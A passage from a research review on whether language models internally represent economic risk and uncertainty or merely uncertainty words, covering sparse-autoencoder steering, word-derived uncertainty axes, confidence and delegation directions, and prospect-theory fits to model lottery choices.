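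where logit converts a probability into log-odds. If the model starts with a 40% chance of choosing Treasuries and the target is 70%, the log-odds have to rise by about 1.25, so with *g* at 0.01 the strength is 125. Equal steps on the reported scale are therefore meant to give equal steps in probability, whereas the written instructions get no such adjustment.

An unrelated direction could also look smooth on this scale, because the formula uses a larger *α* when *g* is small and a negative *α* when *g* is negative. The relevant evidence is that a positive push along this feature favoured Treasuries, as Chen and colleagues' description implies. They report no comparison with random directions.

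The February 2026 version of the paper gives figures for fixed strengths. The model divided $100 between bonds and the S&P 500 while Chen and colleagues steered one of three features. The table shows the average amount in the S&P 500:

| Strength | "Financial performance" | "Financial risk" | "Wealth success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | $27.20 | $47.50 | $29.15 |
| −50 | $29.90 | $39.40 | $30.45 |
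| 0 | $38.45 | $38.45 | $38.45 |
| 50 | $46.40 | $30.80 | $49.25 |
| 100 | $54.95 | $29.55 | $50.25 |

Strengthening the "financial risk" feature moved about $9 out of the S&P 500, and weakening the "financial performance" feature moved out about $11. So worse prospects and higher risk can have similar effects on this task, as they can on Wang and colleagues' investment task.

The February version's feature label describes how risky something is, while the November version's describes a dislike of risk. Both features move the model towards bonds. As with Zhu and colleagues' gambles, we cannot tell from the choice alone whether a feature changes the model's estimate of risk or its aversion to risk.

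### Side effects of instructions and of steering

Chen and colleagues prefer steering to prompting because an instruction can also change concepts it doesn't mention. They told the model to be 100% more risk-averse and compared its feature activations with those under the original prompt. Activations of the Risk Aversion features rose the most, but those for other topics, including Beta and Passive Investing, also changed substantially. The largest of these unintended changes was about half the size of the change in Risk Aversion.

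They do not show the same measurement for steering. Steering at layer 20 adds a single direction, but later layers process the changed vector, which can change other features there. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 features in each of four models and described this kind of steering as "rarely clean".

Duan measured whether a feature pushes the model's next-token scores in the same direction in different contexts. In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine between a feature's effect in one context and its average effect was only about 0.2 in size, where 1 would mean a perfectly consistent effect. Llama 3.1 8B had similar values. Many of Duan's Wikipedia passages do not normally activate the feature, so a risk feature in a financial prompt may behave more consistently. But without the missing measurement, Chen and colleagues' results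 can't establish that steering has fewer side effects than an instruction.

### Two equally risky projects

The best evidence for the feature comes from a choice that risk aversion should not affect. Chen and colleagues offered the model two projects. Project Alpha has a net present value (today's value of its future cash flows, minus its cost) of $12 million, and Project Beta has one of $7 million. The prompt says that both carry exactly the same risk. If *R* is that risk and *b* is how much the model dislikes risk, the difference between their values to the model in millions of dollars is

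$$(12-bR)-(7-bR)=5$$

whatever *b* is. A more risk-averse model should still choose Alpha.

The model chose Alpha at every steering strength, but it switched to Beta once the instructions to be risk-averse were strong enough. These instructions weakened the features for Capital Budgeting and Cost of Capital and strengthened those for Hedging and Beta, although the Beta result is hard to interpret because one of the projects is also called Beta. In another test, the model had to say whether bond prices rise or fall when interest rates increase. It again answered correctly under steering, but it answered incorrectly when instructed to be less risk-averse.

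The project test can expose a wrong label. A feature that makes the model prefer smaller numbers or reason badly might well move the model from stocks to Treasuries, but it should also push the model towards the $7 million project. Treasuries and Project Beta are both option 2, so a feature that favours the answer "2" should also push the model towards the worse project.

The test is less able to detect a bias toward the answer "2" when the model already strongly prefers Alpha. Suppose a feature only adds 3 to the log-odds of "2". A model that chose Treasuries 40% of the time would now choose them 93% of the time, but a model that chose Alpha 99.9% of the time would still choose it 98% of the time and appear to pass. Reporting the change in log-odds instead of probability would reveal this bias.

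Even a perfectly sensitive version of the test wouldn't rule out some mistaken labels. A feature that made the model pessimistic could halve the value of both projects and leave Alpha ahead. A feature for the spread of outcomes would pass too, because the equation holds for any *R* as well as any *b*. The test supports the claim that the feature is related to risk, or at least to how promising an investment looks, but it can't distinguish risk attitude from uncertainty.

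### What the labels rest on

The name "Risk Aversion" comes from the phrases that GPT wrote for that topic. Chen and colleagues asked GPT for short examples that a journalist might use and did not tell it to avoid the topic's usual terms. Many of the phrases probably contain words such as "risk-averse" or "cautious", so a feature that responded only to those words would get a high score.

Their main check on the labels also depends on vocabulary. They steered the model strongly with the top features for each topic, asked it for three economic concepts, and checked whether the words in its answers matched the topic. With Capital Budgeting features, for example, the model wrote "NPV". This shows that the features affect the output, but features tied to particular words would pass this check just as easily.

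Chen and colleagues also consulted Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of features. It describes the feature they chose as "avoidance and caution in various contexts", an attitude that isn't specific to finance. For another feature in the same autoencoder, one language model wrote "terms related to risk, safety, and reliability in various contexts" and another wrote "risks and safety concerns". The first description is about words and the second is about a subject, and a list of passages that activate the feature may fit both.

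Some evidence suggests that the features depend on more than the nearest words. Chen and colleagues gave the model an article about a bank that had lost a client for its exchange-traded funds and was cutting about 200 jobs. Features for Passive Investing stood out when they asked how the news would affect the S&P 500, and features for Human Resources stood out when they asked about employment. The article comes before the question in the prompt, and Gemma processes text from left to right, so the difference must arise after the article, where the model combines it with the question. But the article mentions job cuts, so the example doesn't show a feature activating without its usual vocabulary.

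None of the 46 topics covers uncertainty, volatility or ambiguity. The nearest are financial measures of risk, such as Value at Risk (a threshold that losses should exceed only rarely). The selection rule would also tend to discard a general feature for uncertainty. Chen and colleagues score how evenly a feature's activation is spread over the topics, from 0 for a single topic to 1 for an even spread over all of them, and drop features that score 0.6 or more. For example, a feature that responded equally to the phrases for 23 topics because they describe uncertain outcomes, and not at all to the rest, would score ln 23 / ln 46, or 0.82, and be dropped. The rule makes sense for finding features specific to dividends or inflation, but a shared representation of economic uncertainty should respond across many topics.

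Such autoencoders contain features for expressions of uncertainty. The February version lists two, labelled "statements expressing uncertainty suggestion" and "statements doubt questioning certainty". Chen and colleagues grouped features automatically by the similarity of their labels, and both are in the group they named Sentiment.

In another experiment in the November version, the model judged whether news would increase or decrease an economic quantity, and it could also answer "uncertain". But to find the features that drove the answers, Chen and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "increase" and "decrease". The same method could identify the features that make "uncertain" more likely, and researchers could then check whether those features respond to a coin toss for money.

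### Where a feature activates and what it does

A label may accurately describe the texts that activate a feature but poorly predict the effect of steering with it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that researchers usually test a label at a single steering strength and should try a range of strengths in both directions, among other checks.

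Their clearest example is a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates when the model disclaims human feelings or compares itself with humans. They asked the model open questions, such as which topics fascinate it. Without steering, 97% of its answers contained a disclaimer. Steering the feature at a strength of −200, about a quarter of the typical vector length at that layer, reduced this to 61%. The feature's label would lead us to expect this fall, but not that the model would start to speak as "we" in every answer, up from 6%. The model had not broken down, since its answers remained fluent and used nearly as wide a variety of words as before.

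Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not estimate how often this happens. They screened 50 features in a small Qwen model and found no other convincing case. However, steering strong enough to change Qwen's style also made its text repetitive, which would hide such cases. One of the Qwen features responded largely as its label predicted. They cite earlier research in which features that respond strongly to a concept rarely affect the output strongly.

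A milder mismatch appears in Chen and colleagues' own results. When they strengthened the feature for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds or other assets, the model correctly predicted that a housing crisis would lower the interest rate on Treasury bills. It explained that central banks typically cut rates in a crisis, but didn't mention bond purchases. The feature's effect may be closer to "the central bank responds" than to its label.

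If the risk-aversion feature had a second effect, it would be hard to notice, because the model answers only "1" or "2". When Chen and colleagues calibrate the steering strength, they also rescale the probabilities of these two answers to add up to one, so a model that was about to write nonsense would still appear to make a choice. Asking the steered model to explain its decision, as in the Treasury-bill example, would at least show whether it mentions a wide range of outcomes, a likely loss or a general wish to be careful.

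### Why this feature worked when a word direction hardly did

Zhu and colleagues' word direction barely changed Gemma's bets, but this feature, also selected from text, changed the same model's investments. One reason may be that the feature is a better direction. The autoencoder learned its features from a large amount of running text, and Chen and colleagues could choose from 131,072 of them, whereas the word direction is an average over 39 isolated words. The feature also concerns caution, which is more directly relevant to a choice than "danger" is.

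The steering method also matters. Chen and colleagues calibrated the steering strength to the investment choice. Zhu and colleagues used the same range of strengths for every direction, and their rule for choosing layers could miss it if steering along the word direction made the model more cautious.

The difference in the studies' prompts matters most for whether models represent uncertainty or only the words for it. Zhu and colleagues gave the probabilities and amounts of each gamble. Chen and colleagues wrote "higher risk" next to the stock fund and "low risk" next to Treasuries. The feature had nearly the same effect with two other wordings, but these still called Treasuries "low risk" or "near risk-free". A feature that made the model avoid whatever a text calls risky would work on all of Chen and colleagues' prompts, but would not change how the model treats an 80% chance of $4,000.

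The two results are therefore what we would expect if the representation were tied to risk words, although differences in direction, layer and strength could also explain the contrast. Testing each intervention on the other experiment's prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. If the risk-aversion feature made Gemma prefer a sure $3,000 to the 80% chance of $4,000, whichever option came first, risk words in the prompt could not explain the effect. If the word direction shifted the model's choice toward Treasuries, its failure on the gambles would more likely be due to the lack of risk words in those prompts than to a poor direction.

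## The model's doubt about its own answers

A model's doubt about its own answer differs from economic uncertainty, since a model can be confident about the odds of a very uncertain bet. But researchers have compared words with internal states more thoroughly for doubt than for economic uncertainty. Some derived directions from uncertainty words and tested whether they also detect doubt that doesn't appear in the model's output. Others derived directions from the model's answer probabilities and tested whether they affect the confidence expressed in its output.

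A model's doubt about its answers suits this kind of comparison because researchers can check it against something other than words. They can see whether an answer was wrong and how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers.

### Axes made from words

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, started with two published word lists, one with 61 words that express uncertainty and one with 348 that express certainty. They used a small model that compares meanings to sort both lists into four categories:

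- ambiguity: content that is unclear or open to several readings ("ambiguous", "unclear")
- incompleteness: missing information ("unknown", "undetermined")
- conflicting evidence: claims that cannot all be true ("contradictory", "inconclusive")
- general uncertainty: doubt without a particular cause ("doubtful", "uncertain")

"Ambiguity" here has its everyday meaning and does not refer to unknown probabilities. No category is specifically about the spread of future outcomes.

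The next step turns each word into a direction. In the last layer, a model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing its current vector with a direction for that token. Moving the vector along the direction for "unclear" makes the model more likely to write "unclear". To find the matching direction in an earlier layer, Braun and colleagues need to know how a small change there affects the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A matrix called a Jacobian contains these rates of change. They average it over ordinary text and use it to carry the word's direction back:

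$$\bar J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right],\qquad g_a=\bar J_\ell^{\top}\,w_a$$

where *L* is the last layer, *t′* is the token *t* or a later one, and *w* with index *a* is the last-layer direction for word *a*. Moving the vector in layer *ℓ* along *g* makes the model more disposed to write the word, either now or later.

For each category *c*, they average the directions of the uncertainty words, do the same for the certainty words, and subtract:

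$$b_c=\operatorname{norm}\left(\mu_c^{+}-\mu_c^{-}\right)$$

where norm rescales a vector to length one. The subtraction removes whatever the two lists have in common. What remains may still include a manner of speaking, because the certainty list contains words like "dignified" and "eradicated" alongside "doubtless".

Finally, they adjust the four axes to be at right angles, which is a choice of method and not a discovery about the model. When they instead derive directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence from example prompts, the cosines between those directions are 0.51 to 0.65.

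### Reading doubt that the model does not state

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Braun and colleagues read the residual stream at the marker that ends this reasoning, two-thirds of the way through the layers. They take the vector's positions *α* along the four axes, rescale them to length one, and calculate

$$A=\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\log^2\left(1+e^{2\alpha_c}\right)}$$

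A vector that leans equally towards uncertainty on all four axes scores 2.63, and one that leans equally away from it scores 0.63. *A* reflects whether the state points towards uncertainty words, but a slight lean scores the same as a strong one because of the rescaling.

The U-lens is *A* multiplied by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities during the reasoning. Only *A* comes from words, so it matters more for comparing words with states.

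The test was whether these scores identify wrong answers. Three models each answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, specialist knowledge and trivia. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gets 50%. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone achieved 68.6% on average. Braun and colleagues therefore also compared only answers with reasoning of similar length, which reduced that figure to 52.4% and gave these results:

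| Score | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of listed uncertainty words | 52.1% | 54.4% | 58.6% |
| Average entropy | 66.1% | 68.9% | 62.6% |
| Word-built axes (*A*) | 66.3% | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| U-lens | 68.4% | 71.0% | 68.3% |

The axes built from uncertainty words identify wrong answers about as well as entropy does, although entropy does not depend on those words. Counting the words works much less well. If the axes detect doubt that the text does not state, then the internal state that makes a model likely to write "unclear" also arises when its answer is unreliable but it expresses no doubt, which would not happen if the state represented only the words.

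Braun and colleagues have more direct evidence from the 77% of Gemma 4's reasoning texts that contain none of the listed uncertainty words. The U-lens scored 68.6% on these texts, almost the same as on the full set. But this score includes entropy, which alone gets 66.1% on the full set, and they do not report *A* separately for these texts.

A text can also express doubt without using any of the listed words, as when a model writes "Wait, that can't be right". The words Braun and colleagues print are mostly formal ones, such as "baffling" and "debatable", while reasoning models often hesitate with "wait" or "hmm". In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32B reasoning models and found such a word after at least half of the answers the models proposed partway through their reasoning.

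The axes might also respond to how hard a question looks, since models get hard questions wrong more often. Braun and colleagues generated three answers to each question, so they could have compared right and wrong answers to the same question, but they do not report such a comparison.

The same method gives a cleaner result for emotions, where entropy plays no part. Braun and colleagues built axes from twelve words for each emotion and twelve for its opposite, then applied them to 5,427 Reddit comments that people had labelled. On the 4,801 comments without any of these words, the AUROC was between 72% and 84%, about the same as on the full set. Counting the words achieved only 51% to 67%. The anger axis also separated angry comments from other negative ones better than a general negativity axis did (68.6% against 57.4%). Wang and colleagues' uncertainty direction has not passed a comparable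 test of separating uncertainty from bad news.

### From situations back to words

Braun and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from situations to words. For each category they wrote twelve pairs of short prompts that contained no words for uncertainty. In one prompt, a morning van holds 40 crates, an evening van holds 64, and "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity. "It" could be either van, so the answer could be 30 or 48 crates. In the matching prompt, the morning van was loaded, so the answer is 30.

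They averaged the differences between the vectors in Qwen3.5 and ranked all 248,320 tokens in its vocabulary by how closely their directions matched the result. For ambiguity, "ambiguous" came second, and "uncertain" and "uncertainty" were in the top 15. For conflicting evidence, "controversial" came second and "contentious" fourth. For incompleteness, the closest matches were mostly Chinese and Russian expressions for "cannot" or "unable to", although the prompts were in English, which suggests that the directions do not depend on particular English words.

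This experiment comes close to comparing uncertain situations with the words for them. One prompt even concerns money. Two equally authoritative documents disagree about an account's opening balance. One gives 4,200 pounds and the other 3,900, so with 5% interest the closing balance is either 4,410 or 4,095 pounds. A reader has to infer the uncertainty from these facts. However, the uncertainty is about which record is correct, not how a future event will turn out.

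The result is less conclusive than the lists of words suggest. Even the best-matching tokens had cosines of 0.09 to 0.12 with their directions, compared with about 0.06 for random directions, so most of the difference between the two kinds of prompt is unrelated to those tokens. Braun and colleagues also read three of the four directions at the end of the model's reasoning. If the model had written out its reasoning by then, it could have used the word "ambiguous" itself, and they do not say whether it did.

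The researchers read only the direction for general uncertainty before the model wrote anything. One of the pairs for this direction compares a kitten that weighs 9 kilograms with one that weighs 4. The words closest to the direction included "dubious" and "suspicious", but also "weird", "bizarre" and "prank". The model seems to have represented the claim as implausible, which is different from representing an outcome as uncertain.

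### Steering with the axes

Braun and colleagues then added one axis at a time to Qwen3.5's vectors in 23 consecutive layers while the model processed a simple question. Each addition was 3% to 17% of the vector's length. The model's responses became hesitant and less confident.

But these results are individual examples, without counts over many questions or a comparison with random directions. Each axis was also built to point towards states in which the model is more likely to write words such as "unclear", so we would expect pushing the model along it to produce more doubtful writing. If pushing also changed a decision that does not involve such words, that would be better evidence that the model uses the axis as a concept of doubt.

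### Directions from answer probabilities

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests such a decision. The researchers gave the model factual multiple-choice questions. Starting from its scores for the answer options rather than from words, they looked for directions in the residual stream that track how uncertain those scores are. They then applied the same directions to two other tasks, in which the model states its confidence or decides whether to delegate.

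The delegation task resembles the Delegate Game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), where a model gets a difficult question and chooses whether to answer it or hand it over. This choice reveals the model's doubt, so the model does not have to describe its confidence.

The directions transferred to new datasets and to both tasks. They also became associated with words for declining to answer, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. So a direction that the researchers found without using uncertainty words is connected to both the model's words about its confidence and its behavior. A shared representation of economic uncertainty should produce the same pattern, with the spread of a gamble's outcomes in place of the spread of answer probabilities.

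*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* examines Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Wang and colleagues' experiment. It reports that the pre-trained model's stated confidence already matched its answer probabilities better than chance. Fine-tuning the model only on whether to answer or delegate also improved its stated confidence. Stating confidence and deciding whether to delegate therefore seem to draw on some of the same internal information, although the training may have strengthened the connection.

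Stated confidence and answer probabilities are different signals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, each helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other.

### Sufficient and necessary

Removing the directions from Llama 3.3 70B had weaker and more selective effects than steering did. The researchers conclude that the directions are "sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary".

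A direction is sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. Suppose a model has two signals for doubt. Each is 1 when an answer is uncertain and 0 otherwise, and the model delegates when their sum is at least 1. Adding 1 to the first signal makes the model delegate an easy question, so this signal is sufficient. Removing the first signal on a hard question leaves a sum of 1, and the model still delegates, so the signal is not necessary. If the model delegated only when the sum was 2, each signal would be necessary but not sufficient.

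The weaker effect of removal in Llama 3.3 70B could mean that the model has such a backup, that the directions capture only part of its doubt, or that it often delegates for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar topic. In each case, steering alone would exaggerate how much the model normally relies on these directions. The steering experiments with economic statements and gambles have the same limitation, because they test only sufficiency.

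Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tested necessity more thoroughly. They used sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and sorted the models' answers to multiple-choice questions by whether they were correct and whether the entropy over the four options was high or low. They identified uncertainty features by comparing uncertain and confident answers among the correct ones, and error features by comparing wrong and right answers among the confident ones. Some features appeared in both comparisons. They then set selected features to zero.

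Of the 137 features tested in Llama that appeared only in the comparison for errors, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy when removed. A researcher could use those features to help predict mistakes, even though the model apparently does not need them to answer.

By contrast, removing 55 features that appeared in both comparisons reduced Llama's average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21 on new questions and slightly improved its accuracy. Removing a matched set of random features left the entropy at 0.82. Patel and colleagues had used different questions to select the 55, choosing features whose individual removal lowered entropy without reducing accuracy. These results are good evidence that the spread of Llama's answer probabilities depends on those features.

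Removing a single uncertainty feature near the end of Llama lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points. The feature may help to produce the answer letter, but the experiment did not test whether it is necessary for expressing doubt or delegating.

### One kind of doubt or several

The transfer in Llama 3.3 70B seems to conflict with earlier results. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) trained a separate linear probe on each of 16 datasets, including trivia, school science, mathematics and programming. Each probe learned to predict from a model's internal vector whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe's weights served as the uncertainty direction for that dataset.

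In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes from the best layers were right 58% to 76% of the time on new questions from their own datasets, where guessing would get 50%. On other datasets they usually did little better than guessing. Nearly all the cosines between the probes' directions were close to zero. Mathematics was an exception. In Qwen2.5 7B, directions from three sets of word problems each worked well on the other two, and there was also some transfer between sets of factual questions. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several distinct types of uncertainty.

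The low cosines are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose that two probes find the same true direction *s*, each with an independent error of length *n*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors are almost at right angles to each other and to *s*, so the cosine between the two estimates is about

$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2+n^2}$$

If the error is three times as long as *s*, the cosine is only 0.1. Noise is a weaker explanation for the failed transfer, because it should also have hurt the probes on new questions from their own datasets. But Cohen and colleagues kept each probe's original threshold, which may not suit other datasets. Wang and colleagues' templated direction had this problem.

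The type of probe also affects how well it works on other benchmarks. Braun and colleagues trained probes to recognise wrong answers on one benchmark and tested them on others. The linear probe and two small neural networks lost 10 to 22 percentage points of AUROC, a measure that does not depend on a threshold. A simpler probe, based on the difference between average vectors, lost only 1 to 4 points. A more flexible probe can learn what makes questions difficult in one dataset, so a drop on other datasets does not prove that the model has a separate kind of doubt for each subject.

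Cohen and colleagues' labels also record errors, not doubt. A model may be wrong because it has learned a false date and states it with confidence, or because it makes a mistake partway through a calculation. There is little reason to expect both mistakes to share an internal pattern, even if a single pattern represents doubt.

Cheng and colleagues got very different results when they started from stated confidence. After each answer a model proposed while reasoning, they added a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the difference between the vectors for high and low ratings to get a direction for each of five datasets. Within each model, the cosines between these directions were at least 0.85. Using the same sentence each time probably accounts for some of this agreement, but the direction also worked with two other rating scales.

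More importantly, pushing a model towards low confidence made it more likely to write "Wait" or a similar word after an answer, which the sentence did not ask about, and pushing it towards high confidence made this less likely. The effect was about as large as that of a direction Cheng and colleagues had built from the decision to stop or continue reasoning. But that direction moved the model's stated confidence only 9% to 29% as far as the confidence direction did, so testing only its effect on stated confidence would have suggested that the two directions had little in common.

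Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also report a common component. They built directions from pairs of questions that differ only in a reason for declining to answer. The question might be ambiguous, exceed the model's knowledge, or conflict with human values. Steering with the direction for one reason also affected how often the model declined for the others. But a model can decline a harmful request without any doubt about the answer, so the three directions may share a tendency to refuse rather than a representation of doubt.

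### Inserting doubt from outside

A model can also respond strongly to an expression of doubt without recognising a reason for doubt. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Daniel Theron had four models solve mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the model rated its confidence in that step and in everything so far, each as a percentage. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first error in each flawed solution. In a blind check of 30 solutions, he agreed with Claude on the exact step in 28.

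The models' confidence rarely fell much when they made an error. At the first error, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of its errors, while the other models had drops that large at no more than 1.6% of theirs. When Theron compared steps at the same position, confidence separated sound solutions from flawed ones with an AUROC between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.56.

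Theron then cut the solutions off at the first error, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The same replacement after correct steps served as a comparison. The table shows how often the model reached the right final answer:

| Model | After an error: 95% tag | After an error: 10% tag | After a correct step: 95% tag | After a correct step: 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
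| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The low confidence number helped all four models correct mistakes, but it also made them abandon correct work. When Llama was instructed to re-examine earlier steps whenever its confidence was below 50%, the low number after a correct step reduced its success rate from 76.2% to 53.4%.

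*Nudgeability* (2026) reports a similar pattern for delegation. The researchers inserted a sentence of either doubt or confidence into a model's reasoning, then let the model decide whether to use a tool. Across 18 combinations of model and task, delegation rates typically differed by 20.6 percentage points between the two conditions. Only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's ability to solve the problem alone, 2 points more than with random selection.

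These results suggest that words and numbers expressing doubt can control a model's behaviour without matching its reliability. Theron examined the percentages that the models wrote, not their internal vectors or token probabilities, so the models may have had a useful internal signal of their errors that they failed to put into words. Braun and colleagues' axes suggest that this happens in larger models, although the researchers read the signal only after the reasoning had ended.

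### What carries over to economic uncertainty

Researchers can also use this transfer method to study economic uncertainty. They can derive one direction from uncertainty words and another from situations described without those words, then test each on the other kind of material. Cheng and colleagues' results show why both tests are necessary. For gambles, the standard deviation can serve as a measure that does not depend on wording, as wrong answers do in research on doubt.

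If the word direction and the gamble direction overlap only partly, researchers can also separate the shared part from the rest. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on Gemma 4 31B. The researchers built one direction from stated confidence and another from answer probabilities, split them into shared and unshared parts, and steered the model with the unshared parts. Doing the same with the word and gamble directions could show whether an effect on investments comes from their shared part.

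The findings about doubt may not apply to economic uncertainty. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens every time it writes, so its output always contains some measure of its own doubt. No comparable process requires it to work out how widely a bet's results could vary. A model could therefore have a shared representation of doubt and still represent economic uncertainty only through words.

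The model's doubt can also be mistaken for economic uncertainty, because a statement about an open outcome may be harder to interpret than one about a settled outcome. Maria's coin toss has an uncertain outcome but should be easy to interpret, since the odds and amounts are clear, nothing in the sentence is contradictory, and only the result of the toss is unknown. Braun and colleagues' axes might hardly respond to this sentence, even in a model that represents the $1,000 spread accurately.

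## Choices when a word replaces a probability

Most of the experiments so far need a model's internal vectors, which companies don't release for their strongest models, but anyone can observe a model's choices. Researchers can offer a model the same gamble twice, once as a 70% chance of winning $100 and once as a "likely" win of $100. If the model takes "likely" to mean 70% and uses one representation for both versions, it should treat the two gambles alike.

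This test depends on translating each word into the probability the model assigns to it. If a model treats "maybe" as 40%, a different choice is reasonable when "maybe" replaces 60%.

### From words to numbers

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models what probability a speaker has in mind when, for example, she believes it is "likely" that her boss has two pets. Across 14 expressions of uncertainty, seven of the models matched the most common human answers better than an individual person typically did.

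The models did worse on statements that they could check against their own knowledge. For the same expressions, the six best models gave probabilities that averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. The models' own beliefs about a statement evidently influenced their estimates of what the speaker meant.

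*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) later tested 19 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5, on the words alone, using 11 expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. They differed most from people on "possible", which they put at about 51%, compared with 37% in older human studies.

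Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a probability, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a new conversation what probability the word stands for. The final probability differed from the original by an average of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50% would give an average error of only 25 points. A model like Llama 3 8B therefore has hardly any stable translation between probabilities and words, which a substitution test needs.

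Models may also use these words differently when they describe their own answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions, then calculated which values would best predict whether a model's answers were correct. The two sets differed substantially. But the fitted values reflect the model's uncertainty about its own answers, so they aren't necessarily the right probabilities to use when the same words describe a gamble.

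### One gamble in prospect theory

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, carried out the substitution test with lotteries. They described the models' choices with prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed because people's choices often depart from expected value. The theory replaces each amount *x* with a subjective value *v* and each probability *p* with a weight *w*:

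$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{a} & x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{a} & x<0\end{cases}\qquad w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If *a* is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. If *λ* is above 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. If *γ* is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should.

One question offers these two lotteries:

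- Safe: a 30% chance of $40, otherwise $10. The expected value is $19.
- Risky: a 10% chance of $150, otherwise $5. The expected value is $19.50.

When both prizes are gains, the value of a lottery with a larger prize *x* and a smaller prize *y* is

$$W=v(y)+w(p)\,\bigl(v(x)-v(y)\bigr)$$

For people, Wang, Lin and colleagues give *a* as 0.67 and *γ* as 0.685. Someone with these values gives the 30% chance a weight of 0.33 and the 10% chance a weight of 0.17. They value the safe lottery at about 7.0 and the risky one at about 7.4, so they slightly prefer the risky one.

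If the same person used the true probabilities, they would prefer the safe lottery, 6.8 to 5.5. Exaggerating the 10% chance offsets their caution about money, so they choose the same lottery as someone who only compares expected values. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell the two people apart.

### Seven models, 35 questions

The questionnaire contains 35 pairs of lotteries, which economists had designed to measure these parameters in people. Wang, Lin and colleagues asked each question 256 times. They told the open models to answer without reasoning, and let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but not calculate expected values. They then looked for the parameters that best fit

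$$P(\text{safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(W_{\text{safe}}-W_{\text{risky}})}}$$

In the table, the average error is the difference between the predicted and actual shares of safe choices. The pseudo-R² is zero if the theory predicts no better than assuming a 50% chance for every choice, and higher if it predicts better.

| | *a* | *λ* | *γ* | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | | |
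| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 33 points | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 16 points | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 5 points | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 26 points | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 16 points | 0.23 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 12 points | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 13 points | 0.23 |

Wang, Lin and colleagues accept a fit if the error is at most 20 points and the pseudo-R² is at least 0.10. Llama and Qwen 14B fail both criteria, so their parameters mean little. Even a fit that passes can have parameters that are hard to believe. Qwen 7B passes with a *λ* of 0.01, which would mean that it gives almost no weight to losses. That value and GPT-5-Mini's 4.00 look like the limits of the range that the fitting procedure could search.

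A low pseudo-R² can also mean that a model is erratic rather than that the theory is wrong. If a model took the safe lottery 70% of the time on every question, a theory that predicted exactly this would score only 0.12. Qwen 7B is probably an example, since its error is just 5 points. The formula has no separate term for randomness, so an erratic model may also get a low *a*, which shrinks the differences in value between lotteries and moves the predictions towards 50%.

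### The price of "possible"

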